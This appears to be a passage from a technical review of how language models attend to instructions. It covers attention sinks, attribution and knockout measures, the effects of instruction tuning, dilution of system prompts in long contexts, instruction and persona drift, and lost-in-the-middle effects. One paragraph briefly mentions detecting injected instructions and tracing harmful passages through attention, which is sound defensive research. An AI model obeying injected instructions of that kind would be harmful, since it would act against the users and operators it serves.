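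A result about agents could be misread this way. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing household tasks, science experiments and function calls. When the agents chose an action, they put nearly 80% of their attention on the prompt and the rest on the reasoning they had just written. The prompt included past actions and observations as well as the task, so the 80% is not the share for the instructions alone. It is also an average over all layers and heads, and Liu, Wang and colleagues describe no step that excludes the first token or delimiters. If the first token alone took 50% of the attention, the rest of the prompt would have about 30% and the reasoning about 20%.

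They also use a second measure, which one large attention sink can't dominate: the share of the highest-attention positions that are in the prompt. It was more than half, which they take as a sign that the prompt dominates more than its length would imply. But the prompt was usually much longer than the reasoning, so more than half of a random selection of positions could also have been in the prompt.

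Their gradient measurements are more informative. For each position, they calculated how strongly the loss on the action depended on the vector there. The prompt accounted for 73% to 85% of the total, depending on the model and environment. The first token probably contributed little, because RMSNorm shrinks the gradient that reaches a very long vector. But the total is still biased towards long prompts. In a separate test, they replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different action. With more training, the agents kept more often to the action that the prompt suggested. This shows a growing reliance on the whole prompt, which includes more than the instructions.

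The same problem affects attempts to use attention to trace harmful text. *AttnTrace* (2025) is a method for finding the passages that caused a suspicious answer. It builds on each token's attention weight, averaged over all heads, layers and answer tokens. Without further steps, the first token would often appear to be the main cause. Other researchers have detected injected instructions by looking for a drop in attention to the original instruction.

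### Better measures

The simplest correction is to leave the sinks out of both the instruction and the total. If $I$ is the set of instruction tokens and $S$ the set of sinks, the corrected share for query $t$ is

$$m_t=\frac{\sum_{i\in I\setminus S}A_{t,i}}{1-\sum_{i\in S}A_{t,i}} .$$

If there are no other sinks in the text, the share in the example falls from $0.04/0.44$, or 9.1%, early in the answer to $0.02/0.41$, or 4.9%, later.

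However, leaving out every delimiter can remove real content, such as the summaries that Bigoulaeva and colleagues found on punctuation marks. The image generator Qwen-Image offers a similar example. It places five tokens from a fixed template after the user's description of the picture. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that these five tokens receive 0.19 of the attention from the image, while the whole description receives 0.046, a difference of 6.4 times per token. The template tokens look like sinks, but as the title indicates, they also store meaning from the description. Reporting the attention on delimiters separately is therefore safer than discarding it.

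Another correction takes account of the values. The contribution of the instruction to a head's output has the length

$$c_t=\Big\|\sum_{i\in I}A_{t,i}\,W_O\,v_i\Big\| ,$$

where $W_O$ writes the head's output to the residual stream. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that the value vector of a sink token has much lower variance than those of other tokens, in line with the short values that Gu and colleagues measured. Suppose that, in the example, the first token's value has a length of 0.02 after $W_O$, a delimiter's 0.5 and an ordinary word's 1. Multiplying these by the early attention weights gives 0.01 for the first token, 0.03 for the delimiters and 0.04 for the task words. The task words now come first, although they receive the least attention. This measure still doesn't show whether the contribution changes the answer, since a long vector can point in a direction that has no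 effect on the next token.

To find out, researchers can attribute the output logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, applied the model's final conversion into word scores to the residual stream at intermediate layers. Let $M(h)$ be the score of the answer that the instruction calls for minus the score of a competing answer, both read from the vector $h$. The effect of an attention output $a$ is then

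$$\delta=M(h+a)-M(h).$$

A positive $\delta$ means that attention moved the model towards the instructed answer. The method assumes that the final conversion also makes sense in the middle of the network, and this assumption is less reliable in early layers.

Attention knockout tests a route more directly. It sets chosen logits to $-\infty$ before the softmax, so their attention weights become zero. The other weights then grow by a factor of $1/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the blocked tokens' share of attention, as they do when the first token drops out of the cache. Blocking the task words in the example multiplies the other weights by only 1.04. Blocking the whole system prompt, including its first token, multiplies them by 2.5 and could worsen the model's output for reasons unrelated to the instruction.

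*VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies robot models, blocks the words of the task separately from structural tokens such as start tokens and newlines. It blocks them in several neighbouring layers at once, because the residual stream could otherwise carry the information past a single blocked layer.

### Blocking the routes in multimodal models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues used knockout to study how instructions decide between conflicting sources. They gave two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, an image and a text that supported different answers to the same question. An instruction told the model which source to follow. For each of 2,000 such cases, they blocked one route at a time in groups of three neighbouring layers and measured the effect as

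$$\mathcal I=\operatorname{sign}\big[\tilde P(Y_p)-P(Y_p)\big]\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,\tilde P\big).$$

Here $P$ and $\tilde P$ are the probabilities before and after the knockout, calculated only over the competing answers, and $Y_p$ is the set of answers from the instructed source. The last term measures how far the probabilities moved. A strongly negative score means the blocked route helped the model follow the instruction.

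Blocking attention from the instruction to either the image or the text had a large negative effect, while blocking attention from the answer to either changed almost nothing. In the deeper layers, blocking attention from the answer to the instruction also made the models follow the instruction far less often. In this experiment, the instruction tokens apparently acted as a relay, gathering evidence from the image and text that the answer tokens then drew on.

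The researchers found the same route in a captioning task where a misleading text accompanied the image. They blocked attention in layers 14 to 16 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and scored the captions with three standard measures, where higher scores mean better captions.

| Blocked route | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Image to misleading text | 19.6 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
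| Image to caption | 20.0 | 18.4 | 13.6 |
| Image to instruction | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The last row shows that the model needed this route, but the scores don't show whether it described the misleading text instead or produced something unusable.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested whether the instruction mattered only because it was close to the answer. They compared two groups of words, one naming the source to follow and the other prescribing the format, such as a one-word answer. Blocking the source words from attending to the image and text made the models much less likely to follow the instruction, while blocking the format words made hardly any difference. The result held when they swapped the order of the two groups, so position can't explain it.

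Format words may still matter. The score measures only which source the answer came from, so it would miss an answer in the wrong format. A rule about length also doesn't depend on evidence from an image. The experiment blocked what the format words could attend to, but the model could still attend to the format words while writing the answer.

The decision became visible at the instruction tokens only in deeper layers. In early layers, the instructed answer scored higher than its competitor at these tokens about half the time, which is chance level. In deep layers, it did so in more than 95% of the successful cases. Logit attribution showed that attention consistently pushed towards the instructed answer, even when the model eventually gave the wrong one. The feed-forward blocks had no such consistent effect.

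A few attention heads largely determined whether the model followed the text. Silencing 40 heads at the instruction tokens, about 5% of all heads, lowered the rate of following the text by around 60 percentage points, while silencing random heads had little effect. The important heads seem specific to this decision, since silencing 30 of them lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of compliance with format and content rules, only from 66.4 to 65.3. Only five heads were among both the 40 most important for following text and the 40 most important for following images.

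These results depend on the order of the prompt. The model could gather evidence from the image and text at the instruction's tokens only because the instruction came after both. A system prompt at the start of a chat can't attend to a document that the user supplies later. The model must combine information from the two at a later position, such as the end of the user's message or the position where it is writing.

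### What instruction tuning changes

In 2023, Wu and colleagues reported that instruction tuning led attention heads to capture more word relationships involving instruction verbs. Researchers have since tried to find out whether these heads store the ability to follow instructions or only pass information on.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models on six IFEval tasks, such as avoiding commas or writing only in capital letters. For each task, they took the average difference between the model's internal vectors with and without the instruction. This gave them a direction that stood for the instruction. They then copied the weights of a single component $c$ from the tuned model into the base model and calculated

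$$E(c)=\frac{F(\text{base with tuned }c)-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned})-F(\text{base})},$$

where $F$ measures how closely the model's internal vector points in that direction. A score of 1 would mean that this one component closed the whole gap between the two models.

The components that mattered most were mainly individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks of early layers. In the capital-letters task, disabling a few attention heads in the middle layers sharply reduced compliance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of the ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the heads collect and route a signal that earlier neurons create. In the tuned model, these heads attended much more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model or randomly chosen heads did. Sinks alone are unlikely to explain this difference, because base models have them too.

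Tuning also changed the feed-forward weights more than the attention weights on average. But the experiment may understate the role of attention, because the researchers copied only the query and output matrices of each head. They did not copy the key and value matrices because several heads can share them. They also studied only tasks for which they could find a usable direction, which excluded most IFEval tasks.

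Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that base models already form digests of their instructions. In both base and tuned models, a simple classifier could identify the task described in the instruction from these vectors with more than 98% accuracy. They propose that tuning trains the model to use the digest to select the heads that process the query. Their 1-billion-parameter models used nearly the same heads for different tasks in the early layers, but different heads in later layers.

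This part of their evidence is sensitive to sinks. Their tracing method followed only the strongest attention link from each position in each head, and that link often goes to the first token. When they also allowed the second-strongest link, the set of active heads in the first two layers stayed much the same, with an overlap of 0.81 to 0.91. In layers 4 and 5, the overlap was only 0.18 to 0.27. One would expect such a change if sinks had hidden many of the useful links.

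Training on more complicated instructions may shift the model's focus further. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, trained models on instructions with several linked requirements, such as steps in a fixed order or rules that apply only under some condition. The reward reflected this structure, for instance by ignoring rules whose condition was not met. On IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.9 to 79.7. To see which words had gained importance, they calculated for each token

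$$S_i=\Big|\sum_d \frac{\partial L}{\partial E_{i,d}}\,E_{i,d}\Big| ,$$

where $E_i$ is the token's input vector and $L$ is the loss on the answer. In their example prompts, importance rose most for connecting words such as "First", "then" and "else", and for words that stated a requirement, such as "bullet" and "lowercase".

Ren, He and colleagues describe this as increased attention, but their measure is based on gradients, not attention weights. That is an advantage here, because the gradient includes indirect routes through relays as well as direct reading. But they show only individual prompts, with no average over many instructions, so it isn't clear how general the change is.

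### Attention and compliance

Attention mass, even when measured carefully, may be a poor guide to how much an instruction matters. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* also examines learned vectors that adapt a model to a task in place of a written instruction. In a version with 20 vectors added to the prompt, the vectors received at most 25.2% of the attention in any layer and 2.1% in the last. In a version with 500 vectors supplied as a prefix, their share rose from 52.3% to 94.0%. In both versions, blocking access to the vectors returned accuracy to the unadapted model's level, so the model depended on them. The versions differed in size and random seed, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference in attention.

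With robot models, attention to the instruction can be compared with whether the robot succeeds at the task. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict both future video and a robot's movements. Camera image tokens attend to the instruction in a separate softmax, so attention to image tokens doesn't reduce attention to instruction words. The researchers counted only attention to words that distinguished one instruction from the alternatives in the same scene, and excluded common words and the end-of-text token.

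The researchers compared this attention with the success rate over 20 attempts, for 24 instructions and two versions of a model. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if more attention always went with more success, was −0.010, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.250 to 0.212. The test covered only 12 scenes, so it can't rule out a weak relationship. They also averaged the attention over all layers and heads, which could hide a few heads that matter. And the text encoder had already mixed information between words, so a word they excluded may have carried part of the target's identity.

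Different training methods changed the attention in different ways. The ratio in the table is a geometric average over scenes, so it isn't the third column divided by the second.

| Training | Attention before | Attention after | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene with different instructions, 10,000 updates | 0.161% | 0.143% | 1.006 |
| Same scene with different instructions, 50,000 updates | 0.161% | 0.112% | 0.789 |
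| Extra training to locate the instructed object | 11.163% | 11.296% | 1.173 |

The model in the first row improved its success rate from 11.1% to 47.8% with no significant change in this attention. The model in the last row improved from 5.1% to 65.1%, and its attention rose by an average of 17%. Under every method, the image regions showing the instructed object gained attention to these words relative to the regions showing other objects. But this selectivity didn't predict which individual instructions would succeed either.

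In a further experiment, Ji, Chen and colleagues isolated the part of the image vectors that changed with the instruction, and added 32 times that part to the vectors for the instructed object. This raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0% without retraining. The result suggests that the model had already encoded which object the instruction named, but a learned bias toward another object had outweighed that information.

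## Why instructions lose influence as the context grows

An instruction's keys and values stay unchanged in the cache throughout the conversation, but every new token adds another key that takes some of the attention. Unless attention heads give the instruction increasingly high scores, its share of attention falls. Researchers call this dilution.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose that a context contains $P$ instruction tokens and $n$ other tokens, and that a head's logit for each instruction token is higher by $b$ than its logit for any other token. The softmax then gives each instruction token $e^b$ times the weight of another token, so the instruction's attention mass is

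$$m=\frac{P\,e^{b}}{P\,e^{b}+n}.$$

If a 50-token instruction has an advantage of $b=2$, each of its tokens gets 7.4 times the weight of an ordinary token. The table shows the instruction's share of attention at three context lengths, with and without a sink that takes half of all attention.

| Other tokens | Instruction, no sink | Instruction, with sink | Other text, with sink | Instruction divided by other text |
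|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42.5% | 21.2% | 28.8% | 0.739 |
| 5,000 | 6.9% | 3.4% | 46.6% | 0.074 |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 49.6% | 0.007 |

The sink takes the same proportion of attention from the instruction as from the other text, so it doesn't change their ratio. Rizwan and colleagues argue that a sink that takes half the attention does more harm at a million tokens than at 4,000, but in this model it halves the instruction's share at any length. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the sink shrinks the head's whole output, whereas dilution reduces the proportion of the output that comes from the instruction.

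A sink can also make dilution look milder than it is. If the sink's logit stays fixed, rather than its share of attention, the sink also loses attention as the context grows. The instruction's share then falls from 21.2% at 500 tokens to 5.9% at 5,000, compared with 3.4% in the table, even though its attention relative to other text has dropped just as far.

To keep its share constant, the instruction needs an advantage of

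$$b=\ln\frac{n}{P}+\ln\frac{m}{1-m},$$

which rises by 2.3 whenever the other text becomes ten times longer. Holding 42.5% would take an advantage of 4.3 at 5,000 tokens and 6.6 at 50,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement for a single relevant token among many irrelevant ones. According to *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), dilution is what makes models fail to find documents in contexts of a million tokens. One remedy it studies multiplies the logits by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. The requirement is specific to softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a replacement that can set low weights to exactly zero, so that a few high-scoring tokens keep their share at any length once their advantage passes a fixed threshold.

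Dilution is not severe in every head. With an advantage of 10, the same instruction would still get 96% of the attention among 50,000 other tokens. A head that detects when a rule applies could produce an advantage that large for a few queries. Dilution is most worrying for instructions that need a moderate amount of attention all the time, such as those that set a tone or a role.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, measured dilution in GPT-2 Medium, which they steered with short prefixes such as "Very positive:". Over $t$ generated tokens, the prefix's total attention mass closely followed $C/(t+D)$, as the formula predicts for a constant advantage. However, this total includes the first position, where GPT-2 has its sink, so part of the decline may be in attention to the sink. The steering also weakened as the text grew. With one of the methods they tested, the first half of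 a 512-token text scored 92.5% for the intended sentiment and the second half 74.9%. In 256-token texts the drop was smaller, from 94.3% to 91.8%.

### Drift within eight rounds

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar weakening in chatbots. The researchers had two copies of one chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To test the chatbot at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a probe question and scored the answer with a short program. For the prompt "Always reply in French", for example, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The benchmark had 100 system prompts, covering languages, output formats, characters, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

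In a test of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt as each conversation went on, a failure called instruction drift. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its adherence still fell by 10%. The LLaMA model also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the partner's messages. A model can therefore pick up an instruction from a conversation without attending to the original instruction.

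Li and colleagues suspected that attention was the cause. In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they tracked the share of attention on the system prompt through 12 conversations. It stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply from one reply to the next. The tokens in the user message between replies account for some of each drop. But if dilution by new tokens were the only cause, the share would also have fallen noticeably during each reply.

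Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In a simplified transformer without feed-forward blocks or normalisation, they prove that the vectors of generated tokens stay close to the narrow cone of directions that the system prompt's vectors occupy. The vectors of a user's words can point outside this cone and widen it. The proof doesn't derive the attention weights, though, and a sink inside the system prompt could also produce the plateau. The measurements can't settle the question because they cover only one head, in a different model from the one that drifted. Li and colleagues present the link between attention and drift as a hypothesis.

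They tested it with split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share without retraining. If the prompt has attention mass $\pi$, the method changes this to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and shrinks the weights on all other tokens to make room:

$$A'_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,A_{t,i} & \text{for tokens in the system prompt,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,A_{t,i} & \text{for all others.}\end{cases}$$

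With $k=0.5$, a mass of 0.10 becomes 0.32. Proportions within the prompt don't change, so a sink there gets a proportional share of the increase. In the earlier example of a system prompt with a mass of 0.60, the same setting adds 0.15 to the first token and only 0.01 to the words that state the task. The method can still help because the conversation's share falls from 0.40 to 0.23, so the task words gain relative to the conversation.

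In LLaMA2-chat-70B, stronger settings of split-softmax made the model follow its system prompt more reliably but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax did as well as or better than repeating the system prompt before user messages. Split-softmax worked better early in a 16-turn conversation, but repetition overtook it later. This pattern fits dilution, since each repetition adds fresh instruction tokens, while split-softmax relies on the original tokens' share of attention, which keeps shrinking.

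### Drift in newer models

Recent models still drift from their instructions. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four language models that had not seen the instructions rated the latest segment on a symptom scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Some of that fall may be because a student who has described the whole day has fewer symptoms left to mention.

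Repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35% to 38%. A two-sentence reminder to follow the system prompt slowed it by 22% to 27%, although it restated none of the content. The most effective method, which had another model compare recent behaviour with the target and write a correction, slowed the decline by 87%. Each message stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals with a repetition of the full description and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one. Dilution would explain why a fresh copy helps and why its effect wears off. But Leins and colleagues did not measure attention, and the advantage of the tailored corrections suggests that restoring the missing behaviour took more than repeating the same words.

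Three other findings are hard to explain by dilution alone. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that many of 23 models from 10 organisations changed persona during long coding sessions. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compaction, which replaces much of the history with a summary, did not reliably reverse the change, though it should have helped if context length were the whole problem.

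Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that models drift from their assistant persona even when there is no system prompt to dilute. They identified a direction in the residual stream that separates the usual assistant persona from other characters, and tracked three open models along it through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when users wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message predicted much of a model's position along this direction ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), so the drift depended on the topic of the conversation as well as its length.

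Some failures also come too early for dilution to explain them well. In *Rhea*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks for every response to begin with the letter "o". The chatbot complies in its first answer but not in its second. The researchers attribute this partly to dilution, but a single exchange adds few tokens, so the rule should still have had a large share of the attention. Explaining such cases requires measuring an instruction's influence separately from the other things that change as a conversation goes on.

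### Two prompts, one continuation

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, devised such a measurement. If a model writes freely after two different prompts, it produces two different texts, and any later difference inside the model could come from either the prompt or the text. Xiang therefore followed both prompts with the same human-written continuation $c$ and compared the residual stream at the same token in each run:

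$$\Delta_l(t)=h_l(x'\circ c,\,t)-h_l(x\circ c,\,t).$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, $x$ and $x'$ are the prompts, and $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt ended. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset. Only the prompt can cause it, because everything else is identical.

The main experiment used 400 pairs of prompts, with eight Wikipedia passages as continuations for each pair. The prompts in a pair differed by one word, were paraphrases, were English and French translations of each other, or were unrelated sentences. For each layer, Xiang averaged the offset over the continuations to isolate the part that did not depend on which passage followed. This part shrank roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$, in the length of the text $t$. Ten times as much text leaves a tenth of the offset if $\alpha$ is 1, and a quarter if it is 0.6.

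| Model | First layer, untrained | Last layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | – | 0.95 | 0.55 |

In trained models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the exponents beyond the first few layers were mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. The measurements extend to 1,024 tokens for Pythia and 2,048 for Qwen. Surprisingly, training makes the offset fade faster than it does in a random network.

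The exponent hardly depended on how different the prompts were. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, it was 0.69 for a single changed word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. A bigger difference produced a bigger offset, but it faded at about the same rate. Dilution predicts this because the prompt's share of attention depends on its length, not its meaning. Meaning had some effect, though, since the offset between paraphrases faded more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59.

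The exponent also depended on the text of the continuations. When Xiang shuffled their sentences, the exponent fell by about 0.1 in the last layer of trained Pythia-1b but did not change in untrained Pythia-160m. Coherent text may give trained heads more relevant recent tokens to attend to, but Xiang did not test this.

Part of the fading also comes from changes in the offset's direction. Averaging over continuations cancels any part of the offset whose direction varies with the text that follows the prompt. In layers 6 to 11 of Pythia-160m, the averaged offset faded faster, with an exponent of 0.58 to 0.67, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 for the offset's overall size. Some of the prompt's effect therefore remains but depends on the later text, and the model might still be able to use it.

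### What the relays carry

Xiang then split what each attention block adds to the offset into a direct part and a part relayed through the continuation tokens. In the first layer, the continuation tokens are still identical in both runs, so they have nothing to relay.

Untrained networks spread their attention almost evenly, which makes the process simple enough to calculate. Xiang's model for them is

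$$\delta_l(t)=\delta_{l-1}(t)+\frac{g_l}{P+t}\Big(P+\sum_{j=1}^{t}\delta_{l-1}(j)\Big),$$

where $\delta_l$ is the size of the offset after layer $l$ and $g_l$ is the strength of that layer's contribution. The $P$ inside the brackets is direct reading and the sum is the relay. In the first layer $\delta_0$ is zero, so the offset is proportional to $P/(P+t)$, which is the dilution formula with no advantage for the prompt. With a 30-token prompt and $g=0.66$, a strength that fits untrained Pythia-1b, the relay term in the second layer after 1,000 tokens is already 2.3 times the direct term. With one fitted strength per layer, the model reproduced the curves of all fifteen layers Xiang fitted in that network. It failed in the first blocks of untrained Qwen.

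From the second layer on, relays in untrained Pythia-160m carried 73% to 97% of the late offset, and in the deepest layers their contribution barely faded. Relays therefore account for most of the slow forgetting in untrained networks. Training weakened them, and by step 512 the relay exponent in the last layer had risen from 0.01 to 0.38.

The two parts are harder to interpret at the end of training. In the last layer, the exponent was 0.41 for the direct part and 0.23 for the relay part, but 0.63 for their sum. A sum can fade faster than either part if the parts increasingly cancel, and these two pointed in opposing directions late in the text. This is partly an artefact of softmax, because attention that leaves the prompt has to go to the continuation. Xiang considers only the sum reliable at this stage.

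In the same network, fast forgetting began early in training. The last layer's exponent was 0.41 at step 128, 0.52 at step 256 and 0.68 at step 512, which came after about a billion tokens. Through step 1,000, the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention in every layer Xiang measured. In layer 7, its share rose to 3.1% by step 4,000 and 8.9% by the end of training. So attention sinks cannot have started the forgetting in this model, though they could affect it later. Xiang traced only this one small network through training.

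Raw attention to the prompt predicted the measured exponents only between about steps 512 and 1,000. Earlier, it did not account for the relays. Later, the first token and the delimiters in the prompt dominated the attention weights but carried no information specific to the prompt. Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors did not fix this.

### Why the theorem doesn't give the exponents

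Xiang also proves a limit on how slowly the offset can fade. For a model with $L$ layers and prompts of at most $P$ tokens,

$$\|\Delta_L(t)\|\;\le\;C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that normalisation fixes the length of the vectors that enter the query and key matrices. This bounds the logits, so the prompt's share of attention must eventually be diluted, falling as $1/t$. Layers after the first can relay what earlier tokens absorbed from the prompt, which adds at most one logarithmic factor per layer. The theorem assumes that vectors never come too close to zero before normalisation, a condition Xiang checked on sample texts.

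The theorem doesn't predict the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7, and they don't contradict it, even though it might suggest values near 1. The reason is the size of the constant $C$, which contains a factor $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits that a query produces. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17 to 18, so this factor is above 20 million, and in deep layers it is far larger. The bound is informative only when $t$ is much greater than $P\,e^{D}$. For a 30-token prompt that means more than 700 million tokens, while the measurements stop at about 2,000. Xiang treats the exponents of trained models as observations that still lack a theory.

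The theorem also holds the text fixed. It implies that, for any given text, the prompt eventually has almost no effect on the next token, but in real use the prompt helps determine the text. In a small test with three prompts, Xiang let models generate text freely and trained a classifier to identify which version of the prompt had been used, given 8 to 32 generated tokens. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect changes of detail, wording or genre. It could still detect the prompt's language, with an accuracy of 81% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where chance is 50%. Once a model has begun in French, the French text already in its context keeps it writing in French, even as the offset from the original prompt fades. A rule that applies only once in a long answer would not be reinforced by earlier text in this way.

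### Restoring attention to the prompt

If dilution causes the forgetting, cancelling it should stop the forgetting. Xiang added a bias to the logits between each later query at position $q$ and the prompt's tokens, leaving out the first:

$$s\,\ln\frac{q+1}{P}.$$

At full strength ($s=1$), the bias exactly offsets the growth of the context for a head that spreads its attention evenly. In untrained Pythia-160m, it cut the last layer's exponent from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained network, the exponent fell to 0.25. Fitting the strength separately for each head brought the exponent to about zero but raised perplexity by at least 140%, which makes that version useless in practice.

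Such a strong change might flatten the curve simply by damaging the model. To check this, Xiang applied the same bias to an equally long stretch at the beginning of the continuation as a placebo. The table gives the last layer's exponent in trained Pythia-160m and the rise in perplexity.

| Strength $s$ | Exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
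| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The placebo slows forgetting a little, probably because the boosted tokens come right after the prompt and carry some of its information. Boosting the prompt slows it far more, with a similar increase in perplexity, so damage to the model can't explain the effect. Perplexity may rise less in ordinary use, because the continuations here had nothing to do with the prompts and attending to the prompt could only distract the model.

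Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that more attention to the prompt can preserve the offset. A boost that grows with the text would also counteract a decline that had some other cause, so the experiment doesn't show that dilution is the only thing that erodes the offset.

The bias also changed behaviour. Xiang gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct the system prompt "answer only in French" and had it generate 2,048 tokens. Without the bias, 31% of the outputs were entirely in French, compared with 94% at $s=0.5$. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the bias also raised the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had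 ended.

In the 1.5B model, a constant bias with the same average strength worked as well as one that grew with length, and caused less of this echoing. Results were similar in a test with eight-turn conversations, where the user wrote in English and asked for one chapter of a story after another.

| Bias on the system prompt | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Growing, $s=0.1$ | 84% |
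| Constant, same average | 84% |
| Growing, $s=0.25$ | 91% |
| Constant, same average | 88% |

With 32 conversations per row, these differences are only trends. Still, if the instruction failed mainly because its share of attention shrank over time, a bias that grows with the context should have had an advantage. The logarithm flattens quickly, which weakens the comparison. For a 30-token prompt with $s=0.5$, the growing bias is 1.2 at 300 tokens and 2.1 at 2,048, against a constant of about 1.6. The constant bias is also stronger at the start, when the growing one is close to zero. If the model tends to continue in French once it has begun, extra attention in the first few sentences may matter more than extra attention later.

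## Why the middle of a long prompt is used least

Dilution depends on how many tokens share the attention, not on where they are, so it doesn't explain why models often make worse use of information in the middle of a long prompt than of information near either end. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Liu, Lin and colleagues, gave this effect its name. The brightest stripe also falls at the start of the prompt, but that overlap alone doesn't show that the stripe and the effect explain each other.

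### The U-shaped curve of 2023

Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The 2,655 questions came from real Google searches, and a retrieval system picked other passages that looked relevant. The researchers varied the answer passage's position in the list and counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The table gives accuracy with 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens. The last column gives each model's accuracy with no passages.

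| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it had no passages at all. Its accuracy follows a clear U-shaped curve as the answer moves through the prompt. The pattern is weaker in the other models. Accuracy for Claude and MPT dips by only four or five points in the middle, and LongChat mainly does better when the answer is near the start.

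A second task used text with almost no meaning. Each model received a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude was almost perfect, but the other models' accuracy fell as low as 45.6%. Giving the identifier both before and after the list made every model nearly perfect. Under the causal mask, a pair can't attend to an identifier that comes later, so the early copy lets the model recognize the matching pair as it reads. The same change hardly affected the curve for Wikipedia passages, where finding the answer takes more than matching a string.

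The untuned version of MPT-30B had an even deeper curve than the tuned version, with accuracy varying by nearly 10 points rather than about 4, so instruction tuning did not cause it. Search results are usually ranked by relevance, which may explain a little of the curve. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, accuracy fell slightly at the start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the curve was still U-shaped.

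### How far the effect persists

In longer inputs, facts at the start can lose their advantage over facts in the middle. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text nearest the end. In long inputs, many did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

More training on long texts helps models use the middle of a prompt. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, an open model from the Chinese company Tencent, through such training. On inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first had the most trouble predicting an answer located 30% to 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank substantially with training.

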